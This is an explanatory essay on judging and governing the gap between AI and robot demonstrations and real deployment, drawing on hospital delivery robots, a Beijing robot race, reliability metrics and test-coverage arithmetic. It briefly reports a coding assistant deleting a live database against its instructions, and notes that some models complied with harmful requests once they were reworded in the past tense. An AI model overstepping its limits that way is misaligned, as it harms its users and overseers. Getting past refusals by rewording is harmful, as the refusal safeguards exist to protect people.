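# From AI demonstration to real-world use: judging and governing the gap

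## What a demonstration is, and why moving to real use needs governance

An AI system can work well in a demonstration and still be unfit for the place where an organisation wants to use it. The people who present a demonstration choose the room, the task, the equipment and usually the moment. Nobody makes those choices on a hospital ward in the middle of a shift, and systems that looked finished in demonstrations have needed constant help on wards. After a successful demonstration, a hospital, firm or public body therefore still has to decide whether to let people rely on the system, where, and on whose authority.

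Moxi is a wheeled, one-armed robot, about five feet tall and 300 pounds, that Diligent Robotics, a Texas company, builds to carry supplies, medication and samples around hospitals. Such a machine is easier to demonstrate in an empty corridor than to use in a working hospital. Its arm can work doors and lift buttons, and in 2024 the company announced that its robots had completed more than 100,000 lift rides on their own. In the summer of 2023 MultiCare, a group of 13 hospitals in Washington State, brought Moxi into Good Samaritan Hospital near Seattle. In Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, nurses said the robot lost its way between floors, hesitated in front of lifts and spun in circles when something blocked its charging point. It eventually needed a human handler to walk with it. Nurses stopped giving it blood samples because a late sample would be useless and they would have to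 draw blood again from a critically ill patient. At a second MultiCare hospital, Tacoma General, the robot followed a nurse into a lift and wedged her into a corner, and she had to ride to its floor before she could get out. Good Samaritan stopped using the robot in July 2024 and Tacoma General in August 2025. A MultiCare spokesman said the cost did not match the use, according to *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*.

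Diligent gives a different account. Its chief executive, Andrea Thomaz, told Proof News that MultiCare was an important early partner whose hospitals helped the company improve how the robot handles lifts. According to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026), the company counts nearly 100 robots in more than 25 hospital systems and over 1.3 million completed tasks, and it began supplying a second version in August 2026. Neither side's evidence does much to confirm or refute the other's. The nurses were few, and at Good Samaritan the robot arrived during a contract dispute over staffing. The company's total doesn't show how many deliveries failed or needed a person's help. Both accounts could well be true, since a robot can complete a million tasks nationwide and still not be useful in a particular group of hospitals.

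The case supplies an example for most of the terms that people use in discussing the problem.

| Term | Meaning | With a hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A showing of an AI system under conditions that its presenters choose | The robot carries a package down an empty corridor while managers watch |
| Benchmark | A standard test that scores systems on a fixed set of tasks, so that people can compare them | Every robot attempts the same 200 simulated deliveries |
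| Pilot | Limited use on real work, for a set time and with extra supervision | One ward uses the robot for eight weeks with an engineer on site |
| Deployment | Use on real work, where people rely on the result | A nurse hands over a sample and turns to the next patient |
| Operating environment | Everything the system meets in use, including data, equipment, users, bystanders, rules and connected software | Shared lifts, blocked charging points, hurried staff, privacy rules |
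| Developer | The organisation that builds the system or the model inside it | Diligent Robotics |
| Deployer | The organisation that puts the system to use in its own work | MultiCare |
| Governance | The rules, roles and decisions that settle whether, where and how an organisation uses a system, and who answers for it | Someone has the authority to approve the robot, limit it to linen, or withdraw it |

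The difference between a pilot and a deployment is the easiest of these to overlook. Proof News calls the MultiCare programme a pilot, but it ran for about two years and had 14 robots at its peak. When a nurse sends a sample by robot with no backup, her patient depends on the robot, even if the programme is called a pilot.

### What a successful showing proves

A robot that completes a delivery while managers watch has shown that it can make that delivery. The managers may easily also conclude that it will succeed nearly every time and that nothing bad will happen when it fails. These are claims about reliability and safety, and each needs its own evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how control over AI might fail, makes a similar distinction for much more dangerous abilities. An evaluator who has seen a system complete a task still knows little about when it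 will attempt the task, how often it will succeed, or whether its surroundings would let harm follow.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turned the distinction into measurements. They studied AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. They scored how an agent behaves separately from how often it succeeds on average, a practice taken from aviation, nuclear power and car making. To measure consistency, they ran each task several times, took the share of successful runs, p, computed (2p − 1)², and averaged the results over all the tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time.

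Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of runs. Agent A always completes eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two, so it scores 1 for consistency. Agent B has an 80% chance of success on every task and scores 0.36. A deployer can give A's two failed tasks to a person and trust A with the rest, but someone has to check everything B does. A single demonstration can't reveal this difference, because anyone watching one run of a randomly chosen task has an 80% chance of seeing either agent succeed.

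Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency under identical conditions as only part of reliability. They also measure robustness, by comparing an agent's accuracy before and after a change that shouldn't matter, such as a new date format or a reworded request, and predictability, by checking whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. The nurses at Good Samaritan lacked something like predictability. If they had known in advance which deliveries would go astray, they could have sent the others by robot. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the researchers found that accuracy improved clearly over 24 months of new releases, but reliability improved only slightly. Stronger models have come out since, so the size of that gap may have changed.

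The researchers also treat safety separately, defining it narrowly as how bad the consequences are when an agent breaks a rule it should have kept. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity, where severity runs from 0.25 for a minor breach to 1 for a grave one. An agent that commits a minor breach in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that does something catastrophic in 1% of tasks. Few hospitals would regard the two as equally safe. The researchers also keep safety out of their overall reliability average because averaging hides rare disasters. Their examples of grave violations include Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it.

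A system can also be unreliable but safe. A delivery robot that stops whenever it is unsure would be unreliable but mostly harmless in a wide corridor. If it stopped in front of a lift that a resuscitation team needed, it would be dangerous. So whether a failure is safe depends partly on where it happens, and evidence from one place may not apply to another. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) draws the strict conclusion that a claim of fitness for deployment holds only for a stated combination of system version, task, machine, environment, authority and evidence. For example, tests passed with one gripper do not show that a robot is fit for deployment with another. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the written set of conditions in which a system is meant to work.

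Those conditions also include the people in the building. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) point out in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* that someone has to load a hospital robot, receive the delivery and often clean the machine afterwards, so each trip needs help from the staff the robot is supposed to relieve. They simulated robot deliveries using 33,079 transport requests from a German university hospital. Even under a dispatch rule that took the staff's work into account, 46% of robot trips began when no porter was free, and sending everything by human porter still gave the lowest average lateness. The model's service times are assumptions, and the simulated hospital had porters to spare, which biases the comparison against the robots. But the result fits an older field study they cite, by Mutlu and Forlizzi, in which staff in one hospital unit welcomed a robot that staff in another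 resented because the units differed in workload and interruptions. A demonstration in an empty corridor doesn't show how a robot affects staff who have other work to do.

### Why the step to real use is a governance decision

Engineers can measure much of this, but measurements alone can't settle whether the system is ready. Suppose tests show that a robot delivers 3% of blood samples too late to use. An engineer can establish that figure and perhaps reduce it. Whether 3% is tolerable depends on how ill the patients are, how often porters deliver samples late, and what else the money would buy. Someone with authority over the hospital has to weigh those things.

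In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando, a researcher at Panasonic, goes about as far as anyone in trying to make readiness measurable. He separates capability evidence, which shows that the robot can do the task, from deployment evidence, which covers whether an organisation can install, repair, update, secure and account for the system at a given site. He proposes scoring each dimension and treating some, including safety, as gates. A system that scores below the minimum on any gate is not ready, however well it navigates. The paper presents a concept without new data, and Ando says it sets no universal thresholds. Each field still has to choose its own minimums, which means deciding how much evidence is enough.

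No amount of evidence brings the risk to zero, so someone must also accept the risk that remains. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the voluntary AI guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. It defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives, and deliberately prescribes no level. The guidance, which the institute is now revising, adds that the remaining risk falls on users and other affected people, who are often not the ones who accepted it. It also notes that a developer often does not know how customers will use its product, while a deployer may not notice that its own use carries risks the developer never considered. For example, Diligent could hardly have known which samples Good Samaritan's nurses would consider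 too precious to send.

*AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that want to use AI agents, formally separates three requirements for deployment: evidence that the system can do the work, permission under law, contract and internal policy, and a decision by an accountable person to accept the remaining risk. Meeting one requirement does not meet the others. For example, a system that works may have no legal basis. An organisation may also authorise less than the technology could do, for instance by letting a robot carry linen but not samples.

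The decision has to remain reversible, so someone needs the power to stop the system and a reason to use that power. Where severe harm is occurring or close, NIST advises safely ceasing deployment until the organisation can manage the risk. In the opinion piece *Why governance is the new infrastructure for physical AI*, Ono, the founder of a Japanese company, wants executives to settle what they will never delegate to an algorithm, designers to build in stop rules, and front-line workers to have the right to override the machine without penalty. At MultiCare, the nurses who spoke to Proof News had almost entirely stopped using the robot by the time managers at Tacoma General announced the end of the programme. A withdrawal rule agreed beforehand, such as returning the robot if it still needs a handler after three months, might have brought the formal decision forward. It would also have deprived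 the developer of some of the experience that, on Thomaz's account, made the product better, and test results cannot settle whose interest should prevail.

### Who has called this the central problem

Embodied AI is AI that acts through a physical machine such as a robot or a vehicle. Commenting on the ATxSummit technology conference in Singapore in May 2026, MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation, wrote that the "central governance challenge" is no longer whether anyone can build such systems but whether they can operate safely and reliably in unpredictable surroundings over long periods. Computer Weekly's *Embodied AI steps out of the lab but scaling challenges remain* reports a similar point from a speaker at the conference, Om Nalamasu, chief technology officer of the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials. He said the industry had moved from asking whether it could build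 these machines to asking how to deploy them safely, and called 2025 a year of demos and 2026 a year for pilots. MLex says the problem falls to governance because existing AI rules mostly address harmful online content, and because responsibility for a robot is spread over the AI developer, the robot's manufacturer, chip suppliers and whoever runs the building or network.

*Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) summarises a panel of engineers at the SAE World Congress, a car industry conference held the same spring by the vehicle engineering body SAE International. The panellists took a more practical view and wanted deployment readiness to be a separate milestone from prototype success. By that standard, a working prototype only justifies starting to collect evidence about real use. They pointed to mundane problems such as different lighting, a sensor mounted in another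 position, poor maintenance, or users who behave unexpectedly. For example, a model trained on sharp simulated images may fail because the real camera has a lower resolution. The paper reports professional judgement and does not measure how often such problems occur.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, gives the fullest account of the gap for general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots and agents. It describes an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in tests before release and how they behave in the world, and gives three reasons for it. First, many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are supposed to measure; a multiple-choice test, for example, may reward shortcuts. Second, even sound benchmark results poorly predict behaviour in use. In one study the report cites,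 language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Third, a system has too many possible uses for testers to foresee every way it will fail. For example, some models that refused a harmful request complied when researchers put the same request in the past tense.

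Bengio and colleagues are writing about formal tests, which are usually stricter than demonstrations. If a benchmark with thousands of questions predicts real behaviour poorly, a half-hour demonstration arranged by the seller gives a buyer even less evidence.

The claim is that the gap between demonstrated performance and safe, dependable use is the central governance challenge for every organisation that adopts AI, not only for those that buy robots. One may object that other problems deserve the effort more. To address the gap, an organisation can first find out what the presenters chose, staged or assisted. It can then describe the conditions of use, calculate how much trouble-free operation would be enough evidence, and measure accuracy on its own cases. Next come tests with the people who will use the system and realistic tests of any language model or agent inside it. The organisation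 can then release the system in stages and monitor it, with the division of responsibility and legal duties settled.

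## Finding out what was chosen, staged or assisted in a demonstration

A presenter can mislead a buyer without saying anything false. A video of a robot emptying a dishwasher may be genuine and still leave out the takes in which a plate broke, the engineer holding a remote control, and the weeks of practice with those particular plates. Viewers tend to make favorable assumptions about what they aren't shown.

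Humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people, lead viewers to infer too much from a demonstration more than other machines do. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, published in June 2026, Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the robot maker Agility Robotics, explained that people who see a humanoid dance assume it can do whatever a human dancer could. They would hardly assume the same of a robot arm. Hurst, who competes with some humanoid start-ups, added that many of them exploit this mistake to raise money. Sergey Levine, a Berkeley computer scientist whose own company, Physical Intelligence, also shows off robots, told the same reporter that there is always a gap between a demo and what the robot can really do. Levine wants robots' ability to be measured through large numbers of scored trials in real environments.

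### A record time in Beijing

On 19 April 2026 a humanoid robot named Lightning won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The human world record is about 57 minutes, according to the Associated Press's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). Robots had improved since the previous year, when the winner took 2 hours and 40 minutes and only 6 of 21 entrants finished, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026).

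The organisers had also removed much of what makes a city street difficult. Months earlier, the Beijing Municipal Government (2025) had announced that barriers or strips of greenery would separate the robots from the human runners. Shortly before the race, more than 70 teams rehearsed it at night, from route navigation to emergency response, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Race to Start This Weekend!*. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) noted that the course was premapped and that the robots had a crew of handlers. In comments to that magazine, reported in SlashGear's *A Humanoid Robot Raced In The Beijing Half Marathon*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a robot on a premapped course has no ability to interact with the world, and asked how many support people and vehicles had followed the robots. Beijing Municipal Government's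 *Who is Winner?* (2026) partly answers his question, reporting that a judge in a golf cart accompanied every robot and recorded rule violations, battery swaps and penalties.

The organisers were open about remote control as well. About 40% of the robots found their own way, and people steered the rest. To push teams towards autonomy, the organisers multiplied each steered robot's time by 1.2, Zhou (2026) explains in *Letter from China*. Another robot from Lightning's maker, the Chinese phone company Honor, crossed the line first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, with a person steering it. The multiplier raised its time to about 57 minutes and 59 seconds, and Lightning became champion. The factor of 1.2 is only an incentive and doesn't measure how much the operator contributed to the run. Still, the rule required every team to declare whether a person was steering, which few sales demonstrations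 do.

Published accounts disagree about whether people helped the winner, even though every robot had a judge beside it. Yang (2026) reported in *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half marathon* that Lightning hit a barricade in the final sprint, fell, and finished after "adjustments by staff". Smithsonian magazine gave a similar account. According to Gizmodo's *This Goofy Humanoid Robot Can Run a Half Marathon Faster Than You*, the remote-controlled robot fell and the autonomous one had no such trouble. The two machines look almost identical, which may explain the confusion. The judges' log would presumably show which account is right, but viewers of an ordinary demonstration have no such log.

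Honor's engineer Du Xiaodi said the race's lessons in structural reliability and liquid cooling might carry over to industrial machines. The result is reasonable evidence for that claim, but poor evidence that a humanoid could stock shelves. Factory and warehouse work requires dexterity and perception that a race hardly tests, according to experts in Reuters' *Humanoid robots race past humans in Beijing half-marathon, showing rapid advances* (2026). Brian Machado, who runs the robotics firm Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI (2026) that dancing is easier than most tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything". By contrast, a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each behave differently when a robot picks them up.

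### Tasks and settings that the presenter picks

Levine gives the example of a robot that pours a glass of wine. He said that pouring from any bottle into any glass in any room is much harder than doing a backflip in one stage show. But the presenter brings only one bottle, so the audience can't tell whether the robot could pour from other bottles, into other glasses or in other rooms.

A demonstration is easier to judge when someone other than the developer writes the list of tasks. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published the "Humanoid Olympics", 15 everyday jobs such as opening doors, making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange. Three and a half months later Physical Intelligence announced that its robots had done ten of them. A viewer of the successful takes would not have learned that the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and took four to ten times as long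 as a person at almost every task, as Understanding AI reports. It also reports that the researchers had to steer a robot through 176 successful examples, which gave them about eight hours of data, before one could turn a sock inside out.

Preparation on that scale matters to a buyer because new objects may need preparation too. The same article describes a robot from the Chinese firm Galbot that moved boxes from a shelf to a chute in a pharmaceutical warehouse. It took about 40 seconds per box, and staff had to train it on every new product. Galbot said the training takes five minutes and that newer installations work twice as fast. At that rate, training the robot would take less than an hour a week in a warehouse that adds ten products weekly, but would be a full-time job in one that adds 500.

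A demonstration's success can depend as much on the room as on the object being handled. Many older demonstrations failed if the lighting changed, which is why roboticists at a conference in March 2026 admired a robot from the firm Generalist that took a phone out of its box and put it back. Generalist said it had prepared for only a few days and had done no training for the task in the exhibition hall. Its chief executive, Pete Florence, considers new backgrounds basically a solved problem, at least for his company. He is less sure about new mechanisms. A robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip may not manage one with buckles. By September 2026 Generalist and another firm, Skild AI, had announced models that learn a new task from a single demonstration by a person, so this weakness may be shrinking quickly. A buyer can test for it by bringing an object with an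 unfamiliar mechanism, such as a backpack with buckles.

Presenters also choose when to stop. Unitree's G1 is one of the most common humanoids, and the analyst Reyk Knuhtsen said in July 2026 that its operators get 5 to 15 minutes of work out of it before it needs 10 minutes of rest to cool down. It can therefore work for between a third and three-fifths of each hour, but an audience that watches for four minutes won't see it rest. Some faults take far longer to appear. A few of Agility's robots began to fall over when they crouched, because a circuit board in the leg had flexed over time until crouching disconnected a cable. The fault appeared only after thousands of steps, so even an honest demonstration would not have revealed it.

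### How many takes lie behind one good take

If a robot succeeds in 60% of its attempts and its makers film five, they have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.4⁵) of getting at least one good take to publish. If a hospital gives the same robot eight jobs in a row, the chance that it completes all eight is less than 2% (0.6⁸).

| Success rate per attempt | At least one good take in five | Eight jobs in a row without failure |
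|---|---|---|
| 40% | 92% | 0.07% |
| 60% | 99% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 43% |
| 99% | over 99.999% | 92% |

A good take picked from five attempts tells a buyer almost nothing about whether a robot succeeds 90% of the time or 60%, because the better robot is only 1.01 times as likely to produce one. In a single live attempt, the better robot is 1.5 times as likely to succeed, and it is about 26 times as likely to succeed eight times in a row. The number of attempts therefore matters far more than how good the best one looks. Even a robot that fails four times out of five has a 99% chance of at least one good take in twenty attempts.

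This arithmetic assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that one failure doesn't make the next more likely, but real failures tend to cluster. A robot that can't grip wet cardboard will fail with every wet box, and eight successes with the same dry box won't reveal the problem. Buyers should vary the inputs as well as repeat the task, and they will need far more than eight trials before they can trust a system with anything dangerous.

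Editing can hide slowness as well as failure. Dipam Patel, a robotics researcher at Purdue University, told Ars Technica that robots are usually very slow, partly for safety, and that viewers should check the playback speed. If a robot packs a box in a one-minute clip that runs at four times normal speed, the job took four minutes, so the robot packs 15 boxes an hour, not 60.

### People outside the frame

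In teleoperation a person controls the robot remotely, sometimes by making movements that the robot copies. Patel advises viewers to be very sceptical of a robot's independence unless the company or a research paper explicitly states that it is completely autonomous. Many makers don't state this. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), a small website's check of ten videos from robot makers, found three that were labelled autonomous, all from the firm Figure. One was partly labelled, five did not specify, and the site did not check the tenth. The sample is tiny, and the labels are only the makers' own claims.

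The company 1X launched its household robot Neo in October 2025 as the world's first consumer-ready humanoid for the home. A person off to the side was steering it, according to *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask*, a University of Georgia news article about a robotics conference in Boston. The article gives no source for this claim.

The evidence is also indirect in an earlier and more famous case. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a company event, and Elon Musk told the audience that Optimus was "not a canned video" and was not walled off. Understanding AI concludes that people were apparently controlling the robots remotely because Tesla's software could not yet handle bartending. This is an inference, not an admission by Tesla. If it is right, Musk's two statements were still true, since the robots were physically present and not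 walled off, but guests could easily have concluded that the robots were also acting on their own.

A robot steered remotely by a person can show that its hands and motors can do the job if the control is good enough. This teleoperation is also a normal way to teach robots. But it matters to a buyer because, if each robot needs its own operator, a person is still doing the job from another room. In a hospital or a home, the robot's camera may also let a stranger watch patients or family.

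Other helpers work on site. Ando describes a trained engineer who repeatedly restarts the robot, an operator who rewrites its instructions after it misunderstands them, and a facilities manager who negotiates access before each run. Robotics papers seldom count this labour. It grows with the number of robots, and the next site may not have anyone who can do it. The handler who ended up walking beside the delivery robot at Good Samaritan did this kind of work.

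### What a demonstration can establish

One success is enough to show that a task can be done. When Holson chose his tasks, he thought a robot would need to sense force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensors and rely entirely on cameras. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do, and he didn't need to know their failure rate to learn that. A manager deciding whether to pay for a pilot first has to know whether the task is possible. Even if it is, a product may still be a long way off. Brooks wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a technology reach a deployed robot within ten years of its laboratory demonstration.

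Demonstrations also show progress when the organisers keep the event much the same from year to year, as the Beijing race suggests. Some formats leave the presenter much less room for choice, such as a live showing, where nobody can discard a failed take. Zhou reports that in the week of the race the Chinese firm AgiBot live-streamed its robots working an eight-hour shift on a tablet assembly line, so it could not show only the best five minutes. The company still chose the assembly line, and viewers of a stream can't easily tell who is helping.

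The best demonstration for a buyer is a live one with inputs the buyer has chosen. A hospital could bring twenty items drawn at random from last week's deliveries. The presenters can't have rehearsed with those items, and any failure will be on work the hospital really does. The draw should be random because staff who pick by hand may choose only easy items, or only ones they hope the robot will fail on. Both sides should agree beforehand what counts as success and who may touch the robot.

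### Questions to put to the presenter

The answers to a few questions can change what a demonstration is worth.

| Question | What the answer would change |
|---|---|
| How many attempts did you make, and how many succeeded? | One success in five suggests a rate near 20%. If nobody counted, the video shows only that success is possible. |
| Who steered, touched or restarted the system, and how often? | Count the assisted runs separately and add the helpers' time to the cost. |
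| Which attempts, objects or conditions did you exclude? | Put them back into the count, or keep the system away from them in use. |
| Had the system met this room and these objects before? | If so, ask how long it takes to prepare the system for a new room or object, and who does it. |
| At what speed does the video run, and where are the cuts? | Recalculate how much work the system does in an hour. |
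| How long did it run before a rest, a battery change or a repair? | Plan shifts, spare machines and staff around that interval. |
| May we choose the inputs now? | If yes, the showing becomes a small test. If no, the buyer has evidence only about the presenter's own selection. |

A refusal does not prove that anything is wrong. A presenter may have good safety reasons for not letting visitors hand unfamiliar objects to a heavy machine, and may offer to test those objects the following week. That offer is worth accepting, provided the buyer hears about every attempt. A presenter who can't say how many attempts the team made is a bigger worry, because the company may not know its own failure rate.

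### Keeping the answers on a card

Ando proposes a form for such answers, called a deployment-evidence card. He designed it for research papers, but a buyer could ask a seller to complete one. It is in the spirit of the "model cards" on which developers describe an AI model's intended use and limits. The card identifies the robot and the site, and states the evaluation's length and the number of trials. It also records the number and type of human interventions, the time spent on teleoperation, the setup effort, what the robot does when it can't continue, and the known exclusions. For speed, it gives both the median completion time and the time within which 95% of runs finish, since an average can hide a few very long delays.

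The card's main measure of success is the share of runs that the robot completes without human intervention. An invented example shows why this definition matters. A seller reports that its robot completed 37 of 40 hospital deliveries, or 92.5%. The card shows that someone steered or freed the robot in six of those 37, which leaves 31 unaided deliveries, or 77.5%. The seller also lists ten failed attempts under "exclusions", left out because the lifts were crowded. Counting those, the robot completed 31 of 50 deliveries unaided, or 62%. All three percentages are correct, but a hospital with crowded lifts should plan with 62%. At that rate, the chance of eight successful deliveries in a row is about 2%, compared with 54% at the 92.5% rate.

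Ando also wants authors to write "not measured" wherever they have no evidence, a practice he calls negative reporting. A missing test does not count as a failure, but readers should not assume that the robot would have passed. Negative reporting takes a seller little effort, and it stops buyers from assuming that security and long-term wear are fine because the report doesn't mention them.

Ando acknowledges that no large study has yet shown that his measures predict how robots perform in use. The card's accuracy also depends on whoever fills it in. He recommends using time-stamped records from the machine rather than people's recollections where possible, but these records can contain personal data or failures that a company would rather keep secret. A buyer who can't see them can at least count interventions during a live demonstration and write the number on the card. The buyer should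 also write down the date and software version, because an update may change the results, and keep the card in case of a later dispute over what the seller claimed. The hospital can use the blank fields to work out what its own trial has to measure, and the exclusions as a first list of conditions in which the robot should not be used.

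## Describing the conditions in which the system will work

The exclusions on a deployment-evidence card cover only conditions the seller has already encountered. Before treating a demonstration as evidence about a particular building, a deployer needs descriptions of both the demonstration and the building, written in the same terms, to compare line by line.

The most developed form of such a description is the operational design domain, which comes from automated driving. In June 2026 a United Nations standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft required manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.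 An inspector can check whether a given road on a given morning fits "dual carriageways inside the city boundary, up to 80 km/h, in daylight, with no snow on the surface", but "good roads in fine weather" is too vague to check.

The idea has since been applied beyond road vehicles. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes a mining specification for collision-avoidance systems. It includes scenarios such as a blind approach or a pedestrian walking into the work area, which testers configure for each site.

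### From road conditions to a site envelope

A robot that works indoors among staff can fail for reasons other than physical conditions, so Ando proposes a wider description, the "site envelope". It adds workflow rules, connections to the building's software, network quality, data ownership, permissions and the limits of the AI model, such as instructions it can't interpret reliably. Ando sorts all these conditions into spatial, operational and cognitive boundaries. The envelope is the product E(t) = S(t) × O(t) × C(t), where S(t), O(t) and C(t) are the spatial, operational and cognitive states allowed at time t. The robot is inside the envelope only while it is within all three boundaries.

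In Ando's examples, a hospital robot can be inside its map but outside its envelope because the lifts are overloaded or the staff have changed their routine. A warehouse robot may hit nothing and still fail to finish its work because a software connection times out. A robot arm may be able to grip an object although its model can't classify the object as prohibited. The envelope also varies with time, so the same corridor may be inside it at three in the afternoon but outside it at the evening shift change.

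The description should also include the machine's own condition. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) lists overheating, battery depletion, limited bandwidth and the slow drift of calibration and clocks among the things that degrade large AI models running on robots. A result from a cool, freshly charged robot is therefore evidence only about robots in that condition. For software that reads scans, the description would name the scanner and the mix of patients instead.

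### A hospital delivery robot, line by line

*Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments* (Valner, Masnavi and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that carried blood samples from intensive care to the laboratory at Tartu University Hospital in Estonia. The route had two semi-automatic doors and a narrow, busy corridor. The team published a video of one successful full run, but their list of lessons is more useful to another hospital than the video. Mobile signal can have dead zones. Maps of large areas come out skewed, and a stray mark on the map can register as an obstacle in the middle of an empty corridor. The robot should keep close to the wall and spend as little time as possible near the lifts, and staff must be able to stop it and get it out of the way. When the corridor was congested, the robot should have waited somewhere safe,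 but the system could not detect congestion.

Suppose another hospital wants a robot to take samples from a ward to a laboratory two floors down. Its managers have watched one successful trip, in bright light, along an empty corridor, with an available lift, a strong network and a technician waiting. In this example, each of these five conditions has four possible values, and the demonstration covered only the first value in each row.

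| Condition | 1 (demonstrated) | 2 | 3 | 4 | What the robot must do outside its approved values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Bright and even | Glare from low sun | Dimmed for the night | Patchy, some lamps out | Slow down, and stop by the wall if it loses its position |
| Crowding | Empty | A few people walking | Dense crowd | Parked beds narrow the way | Wait in a marked bay until the way is clear |
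| Lifts | Free | People waiting | Held for an emergency | Out of service | Back away from the doors and call a porter |
| Network | Strong | Slow | Dead spot on the route | Down | Follow a stored route to the nearest bay and flash a light |
| Staff routine | Recipient waiting | Recipient with a patient | Shift handover | Desk unstaffed | Keep the samples locked and alert a second named person |

The last column needs time limits as well. A robot that waits in a bay for forty minutes endangers nobody in the corridor, but the blood sample it carries may become useless. The hospital has to write down how long each kind of sample can wait and who will fetch it.

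### How much of the table can anyone test?

Five conditions with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and the managers saw one of them. If a trip takes 20 minutes, trying every combination once would take 341 hours. A sixth condition with four values would quadruple that.

Testers usually reduce the number of tests by covering every pair of values rather than every combination. In an example from NIST, four on/off settings have 16 possible configurations, but five well-chosen ones include every pair of values for every two settings. The hospital has ten ways to choose two of its five conditions, each with 16 pairs of values, so it has 160 pairs to cover. Each trip covers ten, so at least 16 trips are needed, and 16 are enough if no pair of values occurs twice. Sloane's *A library of over 200 orthogonal arrays* lists a design of this size.

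The table below shows one such set of sixteen trips. The row gives the lighting and the column gives the crowding. The three digits in each cell give the values for lifts, network and staff routine, in that order.

| Lighting | Empty | A few people | Dense crowd | Parked beds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 1-1-1 | 2-3-4 | 3-4-2 | 4-2-3 |
| Glare | 2-2-2 | 1-4-3 | 4-3-1 | 3-1-4 |
| Dimmed | 3-3-3 | 4-1-2 | 1-2-4 | 2-4-1 |
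| Patchy | 4-4-4 | 3-2-1 | 2-1-3 | 1-3-2 |

The top left cell is the demonstration, which leaves fifteen trips. If the hospital cannot stage one of them, it should rearrange the set rather than drop the trip, because dropping it would lose up to ten pairs, most of which may well occur.

Testing every pair of values can still miss a dangerous combination of three. In these sixteen trips, the robot finds the lift held for an emergency at night in an empty corridor and in glare beside parked beds, but never at night beside parked beds. In that case it may have no room to pull aside, and the emergency team may not see it. The five conditions have 640 combinations of three values, and the sixteen trips cover 160 of them, or a quarter. Covering them all would take at least 64 trips.

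Whether that matters depends on how many conditions it takes to cause a failure. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that, for one web server, a single value caused about 40% of failures and a pair caused another 30%, while three or fewer accounted for almost 90%. Testing every pair would have had a chance of exposing about 70% of those failures. A robot's failures in a corridor may well involve more conditions than a web server's. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* cites a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that took four factors together: a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle. The agency says nearly all failures involve six factors or fewer, and suggests testing combinations of five to seven for high assurance. With only five conditions, that means testing all 1,024 combinations.

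Large volumes of testing don't guarantee coverage either. Europe's aviation safety regulator, EASA, asks developers to show complete coverage of the operational design domain. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) measured the coverage of 1.97 million rows of existing simulation data for a system that warns pilots of a collision. They divided each variable into small ranges and removed combinations that could not lead to a crash. For example, their aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, so with ten seconds left it can close a gap of only about 533 feet. A gap of 100 feet counts as a near miss, so they could ignore height differences above 633 feet at that moment. This left 76,416 combinations, of which the data covered 2,001, or 2.6%. The low figure is no surprise,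 because nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, but a developer could easily have presented nearly two million rows as thorough testing.

The largest reduction in that study came earlier, when the researchers cut 55.3 million combinations to 192,000 by treating the other aircraft as flying level and ignoring the previous warning. That is reasonable when demonstrating a method, but in a real approval the description would have to state that it covers only encounters with aircraft in level flight. Otherwise, a reader might take "complete coverage" to include climbing aircraft.

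Stefani and colleagues also point out that a combination counts as covered after a single scenario, whether or not the system behaved correctly. Even if a robot completed each of the 1,024 trips once, its failure rate on each trip would remain unknown.

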